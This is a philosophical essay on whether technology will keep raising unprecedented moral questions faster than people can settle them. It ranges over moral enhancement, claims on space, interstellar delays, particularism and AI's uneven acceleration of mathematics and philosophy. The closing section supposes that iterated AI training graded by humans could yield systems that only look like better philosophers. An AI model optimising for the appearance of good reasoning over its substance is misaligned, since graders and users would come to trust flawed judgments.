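Suppose raiders cross a border and kill ten villagers, and a council of twelve must decide how to respond. Six members take a drug that increases empathy, grieve for the dead and vote to bomb the raiders' village. This is plausible, because *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that more empathy may improve people's behaviour towards their own group but make them retaliate more harshly against outsiders. The other six take a drug that improves memory and concentration. They read the whole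 file, notice that their own soldiers attacked first, and vote for talks. The criterion seems right to treat the vote for talks as insight and the vote for bombing as an effect of the drug.

We can add a thirteenth member who has never felt sympathy for anyone and did not think the villagers' deaths mattered. The empathy drug gives this member an ordinary amount of sympathy, and the deaths now seem terrible. The criterion rules out this verdict as well, though it is hard to believe the member understood the matter better before taking the drug. The criterion can also let through verdicts it should rule out, because people who think faster may just get better at finding excuses for what they already wanted.

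A better test may be what altered people can show to unaltered people. Council members who read the file can point to the page about the earlier attack, and a colleague who took no drug can check it. The thirteenth member has come to care about suffering that everyone else already recognised. Those who want to bomb the village can point only to the ten deaths, which the council knew about from the start. This test works in all three cases, but it could never show that a post-person was right if their reasons were too difficult for anyone else to follow. Ordinary people would have to take the post-person's judgment on trust or risk rejecting a real insight.

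Some alterations would also stop people from wanting to check. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could become permanently certain of a doctrine, or choose to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire. Parents might choose their children's preferences too. If everyone in the minority on a moral question changed their minds this way, the debate would stop and the question would look settled by the test of wide acceptance, even though nobody had found an answer.

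Enhancement could therefore shrink or enlarge the backlog of unsettled moral questions. People with better memories and clearer thinking might settle more questions each year, but people with different feelings might reopen questions their ancestors had settled, even when no relevant fact had changed. Even if people as they are now would converge on answers to a fixed set of questions, altered people might not converge on the same answers.

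### Who may take what nobody owns

Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, and nobody owns the rest. Philosophers have long argued about how people can come to own things that had no owner. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that people acquire land by working on it, as long as they leave enough, and as good, for others. In 1974, Robert Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own that plot, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

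Existing law leaves much of this open. Under the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in 1967, no nation may appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or in any other way. But *Return to the Moon* (Nelson and Schuman, 2026) points out that the treaty also lets countries build stations on the Moon, keep control of their equipment and expect others not to interfere. So in practice, building on the best site may be nearly as good as owning it. Apollo hardware has occupied its spots on the Moon for more than fifty years. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, said the United States wanted to be the first to reach the part of the Moon with ice and sunlight and "claim that for America". NASA was planning to put a nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030.

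The Moon Agreement of 1979 took the opposite approach and declared the Moon the common heritage of humanity. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that this principle makes possible redistribution between countries that can reach space and those that can't. The biggest space powers never joined. The United States and some other countries have since passed laws that provide for private property rights in space.

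Most of this question is old, since arguments about the high seas and colonial land dealt with many of the same issues. But those precedents fit one possibility less well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the first country to exploit the solar system could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. People usually object to land grabs because the previous users lose something. The solar system would have no previous users, so an objection would have to appeal to equality, the danger of so much power, or the opportunities that others had lost.

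Early claims might also be unusually hard to reverse. Even on Earth, land grabs can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Russia increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and that modern Russia is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited. Wars, revolutions and land reforms sometimes redistribute land on Earth, but forced redistribution may be impossible in space if settled star systems are easy to defend. Owners could still sell systems or give them away, but Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the final distribution would depend heavily on who held what at the start.

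The first claims could come quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach. The minimum energy needed to accelerate a one-kilogram probe for each of them to 99% of the speed of light is less than a minute of the Sun's output. Defenders might have the advantage in a war between stars, though this is a guess because nobody has fought one. If they do, people would have to settle who owns what before the first probes arrived, because a better answer found later might be impossible to enforce.

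### Lifeless worlds and future populations

On the usual ranking of moral status, a rock doesn't matter in its own right. If the same is true of a rocky planet, it would be permissible to take Mercury apart to build solar collectors whenever someone would benefit. One test is to imagine that the last person alive is on Mars and blows up Olympus Mons, a volcano more than twice as high as Everest, for fun. Nobody will ever miss it. Anyone who still thinks this is wrong must believe either that the mountain has value of its own or that enjoying such destruction reflects badly on the person. Under the second explanation, mining the mountain would still be permissible, since the wrong lies in destroying it for fun.

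Philosophers were arguing about the value of nature that cannot feel long before anyone could reach another planet, but technology has made the question much more important. On Earth, people could usually leave it open, because a landscape worth protecting nearly always has animals living in it or visitors who enjoy it. Mercury has neither, so people deciding whether to dismantle it could not avoid the question.

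Settling space also raises an old question on a larger scale, whether anyone has a duty to bring future people into existence. The 10 billion reachable galaxies contain 10²¹ stars, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. If one star in a million had a billion inhabitants, there would be 10²⁴ people, more than a hundred trillion times as many as today. Copying digital minds could produce a population of that size quickly.

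McMahan discusses two views that many people would like to hold together. The first is that if one of two people is going to exist, there is a strong reason to choose the one who would have the better life. The second is that there is no significant reason to create a person with a good life instead of creating nobody. Together, these views would mean that humanity may leave the galaxies empty but must make any lives it creates there as good as possible.

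The two views may not be consistent, which McMahan leaves unresolved. If a good life and an excellent life are each exactly as desirable as no life, then the excellent life can't be better than the good one, which contradicts the first view. Someone might avoid the contradiction by denying that existence and non-existence can be compared in this way. Someone who instead accepts that good lives are a reason to create people will think that leaving the galaxies empty is an enormous loss. The same puzzle arises for a couple deciding whether to have a child, so a general answer would probably apply to settling the galaxies as well.

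Settlers would have duties to the people they did create, some of them less familiar. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* notes that people living beyond Earth might be unable to escape to a friendlier regime. It also describes probes that would carry only instructions and build a settlement on arrival, perhaps inhabited by digital minds. Children on Earth don't choose where they are born, but they can dislike the place and try to change it. A founder who designed the inhabitants' preferences could make them content with a bad place. But that problem comes from designing minds and would be just as serious in a data centre on Earth.

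### More than eight years for an answer

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light-years away. No signal can travel faster than light, so someone on Earth who asked a settlement there a question would wait about eight and a half years for the answer, even if the settlement replied immediately. The table shows how many such exchanges would fit into the ten thousand years that MacAskill once suggested for a long reflection.

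| Distance of settlement from Earth | Time for a question and answer | Exchanges in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 8.5 years | about 1,200 |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 50 |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 5 |
| 75,000 light-years (far side of the galaxy) | 150,000 years | 0 |

A debate that needed ten rounds of objection and reply would take 85 years between Earth and Proxima. Any number of debates could go on at the same time, so this delay would not by itself make the backlog of moral questions grow forever. If two questions arose each year and distance added 85 years to each, Little's law implies that 170 more would be open at any time. People could also send their next argument without waiting for a reply. And if two settlements reached the same answer separately, their agreement would be better evidence for it than agreement between neighbours who had been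 influencing each other.

The bigger problem is that settlements can act while they wait. Suppose people on Earth and at Proxima both start debating in 2200 whether to create minds that enjoy servitude. In 2203 the settlers decide it is acceptable and begin creating them. In 2204 someone on Earth finds a serious objection, which reaches Proxima in 2208. By then the settlement may have a million such minds, all happy with their lives and many of them voters. The two societies may still agree in the end, as the assumption of convergence implies, but one of them will have acted on a conclusion it later gives up.

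80,000 Hours warns that if groups settle space independently, getting all of humanity to agree to anything could become much harder, including a ban on a powerful weapon or a period of reflection before irreversible choices. Distant settlers would also feel less pressure to follow shared norms, so their values could drift.

Calling back a fast probe would be harder still. A radio message gains very slowly on a probe traveling at 99% of the speed of light. A message sent one year after launch would catch up only when the probe was 99 light-years away. To reach the probe before it got to Proxima, the message would have to leave Earth within about 16 days of launch, so people would have almost no time to change their minds. This is part of the case for a temporary ban on interstellar probes.

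At the greatest distances, settlers could never reply. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, there is a limit to how far anything that leaves Earth today can ever get, measured on a map that leaves out the expansion. If a probe travels to a galaxy at almost the speed of light, a message sent on arrival can travel only as far as the probe could still have gone, so it can get back to Earth only if the galaxy is less than halfway to the limit. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so about seven-eighths of the galaxies that humanity could settle would be too far away for the settlers ever to tell Earth what they had decided.

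## Whether the supply of new moral questions would run out

Divided minds, altered judges and settlers beyond the reach of radio raise many moral problems, but the supply of new ones could still run out. The argument against a final verdict holds only if technology keeps raising questions that no settled answer covers. Technology might stop doing so if people found a principle general enough for every later case, if philosophers thought of all the cases beforehand, or if inventors ran out of things to invent.

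### A principle for every case

A utilitarian can argue that technology will raise endless factual questions but no new moral ones. If the right act is always the one that produces the most total welfare, then when someone invents a way to merge two minds, people only need to find out how merging affects welfare. That is a question of fact, like whether a drug works.

This objection does not assume that anyone can do the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which people use to decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is a standard for success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is a more helpful guide for an investor. Utilitarians usually treat their principle as a standard. A society that had settled on utilitarianism would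 still have to write rules for copied debtors, and might revise them often, but it would disagree only about the rules' effects.

However, a new case can show that a principle was ambiguous all along. Briggs and Nolan's *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* combines utilitarian-style maximising with David Lewis's view that the people who result from a division existed before it and shared one body. Suppose someone offers Joan a cookie just before she makes 1,000 copies of herself. If all 1,001 later Joans already share her body, 1,001 people will enjoy the cookie. Even if her neighbour would enjoy it 1,000 times as much as any one of them, the combined views imply that Joan should have it, because 1,001 units of pleasure are more than 1,000.

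A utilitarian can avoid this result by adding up experiences instead of how well each person does, so that Joan's pleasure counts once. But "produce the most total welfare" does not specify which to add. The two totals matched in every case people had considered until someone thought of people dividing, so there was no reason to ask. Choosing between them takes philosophical argument, and measuring Joan's pleasure would not help.

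Schwitzgebel and Garza have a more general reason to doubt that a principle could answer every case in advance. They compare moral intuition with intuitive physics, which works well for throwing stones and loading baskets but fails for very small or very fast things. For example, if a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h, adding the speeds gives 105 km/h relative to the ground. The error is far too small to notice, so nobody could have discovered by studying trains that this method fails at much higher speeds. If a spacecraft leaves Earth at 90% of the speed of light and fires a probe forward at 90% of the speed of light relative to itself, the probe recedes from Earth at about 99.4% of the speed of light, not 180%.

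People have tested their moral principles only on ordinary lives. No voter has ever been copied, so "one vote for each separate mind" and "one vote shared by each original and all its copies" give the same result in every past election, and those elections can't show which principle to accept.

Physicists could correct their intuitions by measuring fast particles. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that ethics has a similar replacement for intuition, because people choose between moral theories partly by asking which of them give plausible verdicts. Their example is hedonium, meaning whatever material generates pleasure most efficiently. If only total happiness matters, humanity might have a duty to turn itself and the rest of the solar system into hedonium. Most people would see this as a reason to reject the theory. But if human intuitions are unreliable so far from ordinary life, perhaps the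 theory is right and people are too attached to old ways of thinking to see it. So a strange case could lead people to abandon a principle they had accepted or to return to one they had rejected.

This doesn't mean every principle will come back into question. Schwitzgebel and Garza think some moral facts are "implacable". We already know, for instance, that it would be a disaster to build large numbers of AI systems as self-aware as humans, and as capable of suffering, in order to torture and kill them for trivial reasons. The principles most likely to come back into question are those that depend on something the new beings lack, such as a fixed number of individuals.

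In a comment on *How robots and monsters might break*, one reader rejected the Kantian answer that people could deal with any rational being, however strange, within a moral framework they already have, because it can respond to reasons. The reader argued that humans understand each other through interpretive tricks, and nobody knows how far those tricks work on other beings. Schwitzgebel mostly agreed, but replied that long-lived beings would probably aim to preserve themselves or their species, which would make them partly understandable.

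### Moral facts that depend on reactions

Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest a partial solution. On one view of colour, an object is brown if ordinary people in normal conditions would see it as brown. Similarly, perhaps an act is right, roughly, if ordinary people would regard it as right after thinking carefully enough. That would limit how wrong people could be when thinking at their best, and let them influence the answer by shaping their own future reactions. One society might give a fission-fusion monster a vote for each of its parts, another might give it a single vote, and each might raise children who find their own society's rule obviously fair.

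Ethics might then settle into "one or more coherent solutions". If there were several, people could settle every question without all agreeing on the answers. Groups with different solutions would also need rules for dealing with each other, for instance when a being with a million votes at home moved to a country that allowed it one. So even if reflection can bring people to agree on any fixed set of questions, it may do so only among those who start from similar practices.

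The comparison with colour also raises a problem about enhancement. If everyone's eyes changed, people would have to decide whether ripe tomatoes had changed colour or only looked different. Similarly, if implants changed everyone's moral reactions, people would have to decide whether the moral facts had changed too. They could avoid this by tying the facts to the reactions of unaltered humans. But unaltered humans may have no stable reaction to a fission-fusion monster, and then there might be no moral fact about it.

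### If no principle could close the list

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral thought depends on principles at all, a view called moral particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that the core of this view is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature can be a reason for something in one case, a reason against it in another and no reason at all in a third. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Likewise, illegality usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour of doing it as a protest against an intrusive law.

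If all moral reasons work this way, a rule such as "a copy owes whatever the original owed" could always fail in some new case, and no principle could close the list of questions. This seems to support the argument for an endless supply, but it applies equally to ordinary cases. If past answers never determine new ones, an ordinary promise to a neighbour raises an unprecedented question as surely as a merged mind does, and new questions would keep coming even if technology stopped tomorrow. Nobody would find that alarming, since people deal with most such questions in seconds.

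Particularists can explain how people do this. Experienced judges know many ways in which a feature like cruelty can matter, just as English speakers know many uses of "and", including the one in "two and two make four". Past cases show these judges how such a feature may well matter in the next case, but not how it must. Past cases are a weaker guide the more the new case differs from them, so for a particularist, having a precedent is a matter of degree. A judge may know a great deal about broken promises, for example, without having met two people who both remember making the same one.

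Richard Holton takes a position in between, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls principled particularism. He holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. A principle such as "lying is wrong" applies only if no other principle supersedes it in the circumstances. This view would suit the argument, because people could settle each question by finding a principle and still need another for a later question.

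Defenders of principles reply that reasons can vary in an orderly way. Kant arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. The weight of happiness then varies from case to case, but according to a single rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge reliably across the full range of new circumstances, and could do so only if a finite number of considerations mattered, in regular ways. If they are right, the supply of unprecedented questions could end. Mark Schroeder objects that they overestimate how wise people can be. And the evidence for human wisdom comes from human life, so it gives little reason to expect reliable judgements about beings that divide and merge.

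### Questions that philosophers asked early

Even if no principle answers every case in advance, philosophers might anticipate the cases. Parfit published his case of the divided man in 1984, when there was no prospect of dividing a person. If philosophers could list every moral question that technology will ever raise, and the list was finite, people could start work on it now and eventually finish.

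Thought experiments may already have settled one general principle about digital minds. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the great lesson of science fiction about robots, simulated people and conscious spaceships is that a being matters because of how it thinks, what it feels and how it relates to others, not because of its body or materials. Someone who doubts that computers can feel anything could still accept this, so people might agree on it before the first digital mind exists.

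Philosophers have made less progress on division. More than forty years after Parfit described the case, they still disagree about whether the man survives. The case was hypothetical, so Parfit did not have to decide which patient would own the man's house.

Early discussion can still save time. Suppose technology raises two new moral questions a year and each takes 50 years to settle, so 100 are open at any time. Suppose also that philosophers think of half of them 40 years before the technology arrives, and make as much progress as they would with real cases. Those questions stay open for ten years after the technology arrives, so the number of open questions about existing technology falls from 100 to 1 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 60. But if AI compressed a century of technology into a decade, 40 years' notice could shrink to four.

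Real cases also contain things that imagined ones leave out. Someone who invents a thought experiment can stipulate the facts, as Parfit did when he supposed that either half of the brain could support the man's whole mind. Doctors who treated patients on ventilators had to discover the facts, including that a body could live for years after the brain had died. The people in real cases can also speak for themselves. Joan's copies could say whether they minded merging, and their answer might matter more than a philosopher's guess.

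People also have to learn to live with a technology, which is hard to do just by imagining it. Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, expects that AI systems with backup copies would require new words, concepts and customs. Suppose a woman dies on Tuesday and a copy from last month wakes up on Wednesday. A philosopher could propose a rule today about whether her husband should hold a funeral, but might not foresee what the husband or the copy would want. In his 2026 draft on strange minds, Schwitzgebel suggests it would take "stunning optimism" to expect well-considered policies before society has made many regrettable mistakes.

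Real cases can mislead too. After watching Honda's small humanoid robot ASIMO dance and kick footballs at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he and Garza assume it has no more capacity for suffering than a laptop. A machine that could suffer but looked like a filing cabinet might get much less sympathy than it deserved. In such cases, a careful thought experiment might be a better guide than meeting the machine.

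Some harms may be impossible to imagine beforehand. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses ten ethical challenges in how a fictional company, OpenMind, treats an AI called Emma, then adds the challenge of showing that there are no others. Emma's mind is closely based on the structure of a human brain, but an unusual process has shaped it, so she might suffer "alien harms" that humans can neither undergo nor imagine undergoing. The paper compares this to Thomas Nagel's example of the bat. People can accept that there is something it is like to be a bat without knowing what it is like. Similarly, they can foresee that Emma might suffer in some unfamiliar way, but they can't ask whether that would be worse than being switched off, because they don't know what the suffering would be.

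The last century suggests that this kind of ignorance is common. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many of the century's major challenges and new ideas were not even close to foreseeable in 1925, however hard someone tried. Some were foreseeable, such as atomic bombs, which H. G. Wells had put in a novel in 1914. But in 1925 the theory of computation was still about a decade away, so it would have been hard even to explain why anyone might ask whether a computer program was property or an idea. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most future technologies may be ones nobody has yet imagined, and that new concepts are even harder to predict.

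That is a judgement about the period, not a count of the questions, but it suggests that anyone is very unlikely to be able to write the full list now. The list could still be finite.

### After the last invention

Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean a state in which humanity's productive capacity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Nearly every technology that physics allows would then exist, so few inventions would be left to raise new moral questions.

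AI could bring technological maturity sooner. Suppose technology will raise 1,000 more new moral questions before maturity, at a steady rate, and each takes 50 years to settle. If maturity is 10,000 years away, about five questions are open at a time, and people settle the last one after about 10,050 years. If AI brings maturity within a century, about 500 questions are open at once in the second half of that century. If people can work on that many at once, they settle the last one after about 150 years. Faster technology could therefore let people settle all the questions much sooner, but the years before then would be much harder because so many would be open at once.

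New moral questions might still arise after technological maturity, though. A civilization that can build any possible mind may not have built them all, just as people still write unexpected books even though a printing press can print any text. Most new minds might raise no new moral problem, but one with unfamiliar needs or feelings could.

New questions could also come from combining old technologies. A hundred technologies form 161,700 groups of three. If only one group in a thousand raised a question that earlier answers did not cover, there would be more than 160 new questions. For example, suppose a couple merge into one person for a year, and the merged person has a child and then divides into three people. The law might have clear rules for parenthood, mergers and divisions and still not settle whether the child has one parent, two or three.

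New customs can have the same effect. Suppose everyone in a society began merging with their neighbours each winter and separating in spring. Even if merging itself were already ten thousand years old, people would have to decide whether a promise made by a merged neighbourhood in January bound each neighbour in June. The rule for joint borrowers might be good enough, or it might make everyone unwilling to merge. Either way, people would have to work out whether an old answer applied to a way of life that nobody had tried before.

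New concepts could raise questions without any new technology or custom. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that humans may wrongly assume that rights, duties, utility and similar ideas cover the whole of ethics, and that AI systems far more intelligent than humans might add others. This is hard to assess because nobody can give an example of a moral concept beyond human understanding. But people have made more modest additions before. MacAskill and Moorhouse list population ethics among the new fields of the last century. They also describe a state of "philosophical maturity", in which people understand the world's broad concepts as well as is feasible. The supply of questions might run out only when both technology and philosophy had matured.

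### How long the supply has to last

Technology probably won't raise new moral questions literally forever. Humanity may not last forever. Physicists also generally think that a region of limited size and energy can be arranged in only finitely many distinguishable ways, and humanity can reach only a limited part of the universe. Anyone could then be in only finitely many situations, so only finitely many could raise a practical question. The number is so large that the limit would make no difference to people's plans, but it means that the variety of possible minds isn't enough to prove that the supply of questions is endless.

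Whether the supply is endless also matters less than how the questions are spread over time. Suppose technology raises 20 unprecedented questions in the first year. In one case, the number of new questions falls by 1% each year. In the other, it is 20 divided by the year number, so 10 in the second year and 2 in the tenth.

| | Falls by 1% a year | 20 divided by the year |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in the first 10 years | about 190 | about 60 |
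| New questions in the first 1,000 years | about 2,000 | about 150 |
| Total if time never ended | 2,000 | no limit |
| Rate after a million years | practically zero | one every 50,000 years |

Only the second supply is endless, but it is much less of a burden. If each question took 50 years to settle, then after a million years people would have an unsettled question roughly a thousandth of the time. The first supply eventually runs out, but for centuries people have far more to deal with from it than from the second.

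It is therefore better to claim only that technology will keep raising unprecedented questions for longer than some irreversible decisions can be delayed. This is much easier to defend, because it could be true even if people recognised a correct general principle after several centuries of strange cases, or if technology reached maturity, as long as the decisions came first. Some of them probably would. Countries may have only a few years after the first digital minds appear to decide whether such minds can vote, whereas doctors and philosophers have argued about brain death for more than half a century. Someone could launch a probe towards another star long before most of the minds that might want to live there exist.

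Even the weaker claim holds only if the later questions are relevant to the earlier decisions. A puzzle about the child of a merged couple would not change who should own the planets around Proxima Centauri. But people might later create a kind of mind whose welfare depended on conditions found only around certain stars, and realise that they should have kept some of those stars free.

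## Whether AI would speed up moral reflection as much as technology

If AI sped up moral reflection and technological progress tenfold, people could face a century's worth of moral questions in a decade without falling further behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. So whether moral questions arrive faster than people settle them depends on how unevenly AI speeds up technology and reflection.

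MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technological progress to speed up because AI labour is growing much faster than human labour. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these are equivalent to about 13.5 times as much computing every year. Better ways of using a model after training, such as giving it tools, add roughly another factor of three. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. This growth makes little difference to the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI does about as much as humans, the total grows far faster than before.

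Human beings would not speed up in the same way. If the world moved ten times faster, someone awake for 16 hours and 40 minutes a day would have only an hour and 40 minutes to think about each day's worth of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people being awake for only that long each day. In their compressed version of the twentieth century, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the American side would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

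Institutions follow their own schedules. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one reason may be a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If the world moved ten times faster, ten months' worth of developments would happen in that month. A legislature could shorten the notice period, but outsiders would then have less time to read the evidence.

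MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some kinds of research to speed up more than others. Mathematics and computer science should gain the most because they advance through reasoning and simulation, while drug development and particle physics depend on slow or expensive experiments. This could affect which moral questions come first. Questions about copying and merging digital minds might arrive early because doing so is largely a software problem, whereas a drug that changed people's moral feelings would still need years of trials. Like mathematics, moral philosophy doesn't need a laboratory, so by this criterion it should be one of the subjects that speed up most.

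### Why Wei Dai expects philosophy to lag

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, discussed AI systems that learn what people value by observing them. Armstrong thought such a system would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and keep doing it well in "situations we can't currently imagine". A commenter on the post suggested that AI assistants would help with essentially every task, including moral philosophy.

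Wei Dai disagreed. He said computers had helped earliest and most with the activities that people understood best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, chess and finding proofs. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, because people find it hard to say what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or even how they would recognise a correct answer.

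More recently, Dai has given another reason, based on how companies train AI. Training requires either enormous amounts of data or quick, easy feedback, and philosophy has little of either. A company can give a model a million programming problems and run each program to see whether it works. It could also write a million questions about copied debtors, but nobody has the answers needed to grade the responses. In June 2026, Dai and Moorhouse discussed on Forethought's podcast whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

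Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher commenting under Armstrong's post, thought Dai was overestimating how unevenly AI would help. He also expected the total harm from philosophical mistakes to be modest over "the next subjective century". He held neither view firmly, and allowed that a lack of philosophical understanding could be harmful in some cases, such as deciding how much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of speed.

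A subjective century is presumably a hundred years as experienced by whoever lives through them. If AI compresses a century of developments into a decade, Christiano's reassurance might apply only to the next ten calendar years. His estimate of the loss could also be right even if unsettled questions were accumulating, as long as people could correct most of their mistakes later.

Even a temporary lag in reflection could leave a lasting backlog of moral questions. Suppose technology raises two moral questions a year and people settle two. AI then makes technology ten times faster in 2030, but doesn't do the same for reflection until 2035. In those five years technology raises 100 questions and people settle ten. The other 90 are still open when reflection catches up in speed, and people can clear the backlog only if reflection then becomes faster than technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse have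 a related worry that some of the largest decisions will come before there is any superintelligent AI that people can trust to help with them.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematics has since become the clearest example of the pattern Dai described. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Claude did raise the share of these zeros known to lie on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

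In September an internal OpenAI model solved a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, it was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

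Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) recounts that Alpöge started in a simpler area of mathematics, then directed the search towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The result was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

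The proof is still hard to understand. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Experts did manage to unpack the October proof, which Quanta Magazine contrasts with other recent AI proofs. Mathematicians know the Riemann proof is correct but still want to understand it. When Jack Thorne gave a talk about it in Cambridge, the crowd nearly burst the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

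Settling a question involves finding an argument, checking it, and getting people to accept the conclusion for good reasons. For the Riemann hypothesis, AI sped up the search, and computers checked the proof in about a day. Mathematicians accepted the result quickly because they have good reason to trust the checking programs, even if they cannot follow the proof. There is no such program for checking whether each of Joan's copies deserves a vote.

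### Is philosophy a special case?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one science among others. It is not a natural science, but neither is mathematics or computer science, and its methods differ from those of chemistry just as those of mathematics do. He thinks philosophy, like other sciences, advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre. If he is right, AI methods that work across the other sciences have a good chance of working in philosophy too, and AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 is an encouraging sign.

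Even if philosophy is a science, it lacks the feedback that other sciences get. An AI system that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would soon write programs that failed, and one with false beliefs about chemistry would design batteries that didn't work. But a system that wrongly believed merging two minds was harmless could merge people for centuries without any result revealing the mistake. Philosophers also lack explicit rules for what counts as a good moral argument, whereas mathematicians have such rules for proofs, and the proof checker Lean depends on them.

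Philosophy may look slower than it is because of how people use the word. Physics was once part of philosophy and became a separate subject as people found reliable methods for it. If people stop calling a subject philosophy once it starts making steady progress, whatever remains will always look stuck. AI might therefore settle many moral questions, and so shrink the backlog, without making philosophy look any faster, because people would no longer call those questions philosophical.

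Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One of the arguments is that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with signs of age. Evolution selected for reproduction and gave people the ability to work such things out only as a by-product, so engineers who aim directly at philosophical ability should be able to do at least as well.

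This is a decent argument that AI can learn to reason about things it cannot test. But nearly everyone agrees about the age of the universe, while philosophers still disagree about Parfit's divided man. The 60% is also only the chance that such an AI is possible in principle, and Bentham's Bulldog does not say when it might arrive. If it came fifty years after AI had transformed technology, moral questions could still arrive faster than people settled them in the meantime.

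Bentham's Bulldog also argues that progress in philosophy could be quick once AI is good at it, because philosophers don't have to run experiments. Dai has come to find this argument somewhat persuasive. In one comment, he says AI could plausibly speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science and technology, which may have to wait for experimental results, though he is not sure what follows from this.

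But moral reflection sometimes has to wait for results, as it did with home pregnancy tests and brain death. If people who merge tend to be happy for twenty years and then regret it, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human might still need twenty years to find out, unless it could predict the regret.

### Teaching AI to be a better philosopher

Some philosophers already find AI useful. A speaker at a University of Oxford (2026) event on AI said they routinely use it to clarify views in theoretical philosophy and work out arguments. The podcast host Rob Wiblin introduces a February 2026 interview with MacAskill as covering how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers as better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students and professional philosophers.

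A tool can be useful to philosophers without helping them settle anything. Clay and Ontiveros write in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that it will probably increase philosophical progress significantly. Writing surely helped philosophy by letting arguments outlive the people who made them and reach readers far away. But philosophers still disagree about many of the questions in Plato's dialogues, so AI could be as important as writing and still leave most moral questions open for a long time.

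Bentham's Bulldog describes a way to train AI for philosophy without an answer key. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, a reader can tell that Parfit is very good without being able to write like him. So human philosophers could grade AI systems on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and companies could use the grades to train systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder".

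Graders may reward work that only looks better. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of producing a better philosopher and a 10% chance of producing a merely more impressive one. The chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several series of rounds with different graders and trusting the answers on which the resulting systems agree. But agreement would be weaker evidence if the systems had all learned from the same human writings, since they might share errors.

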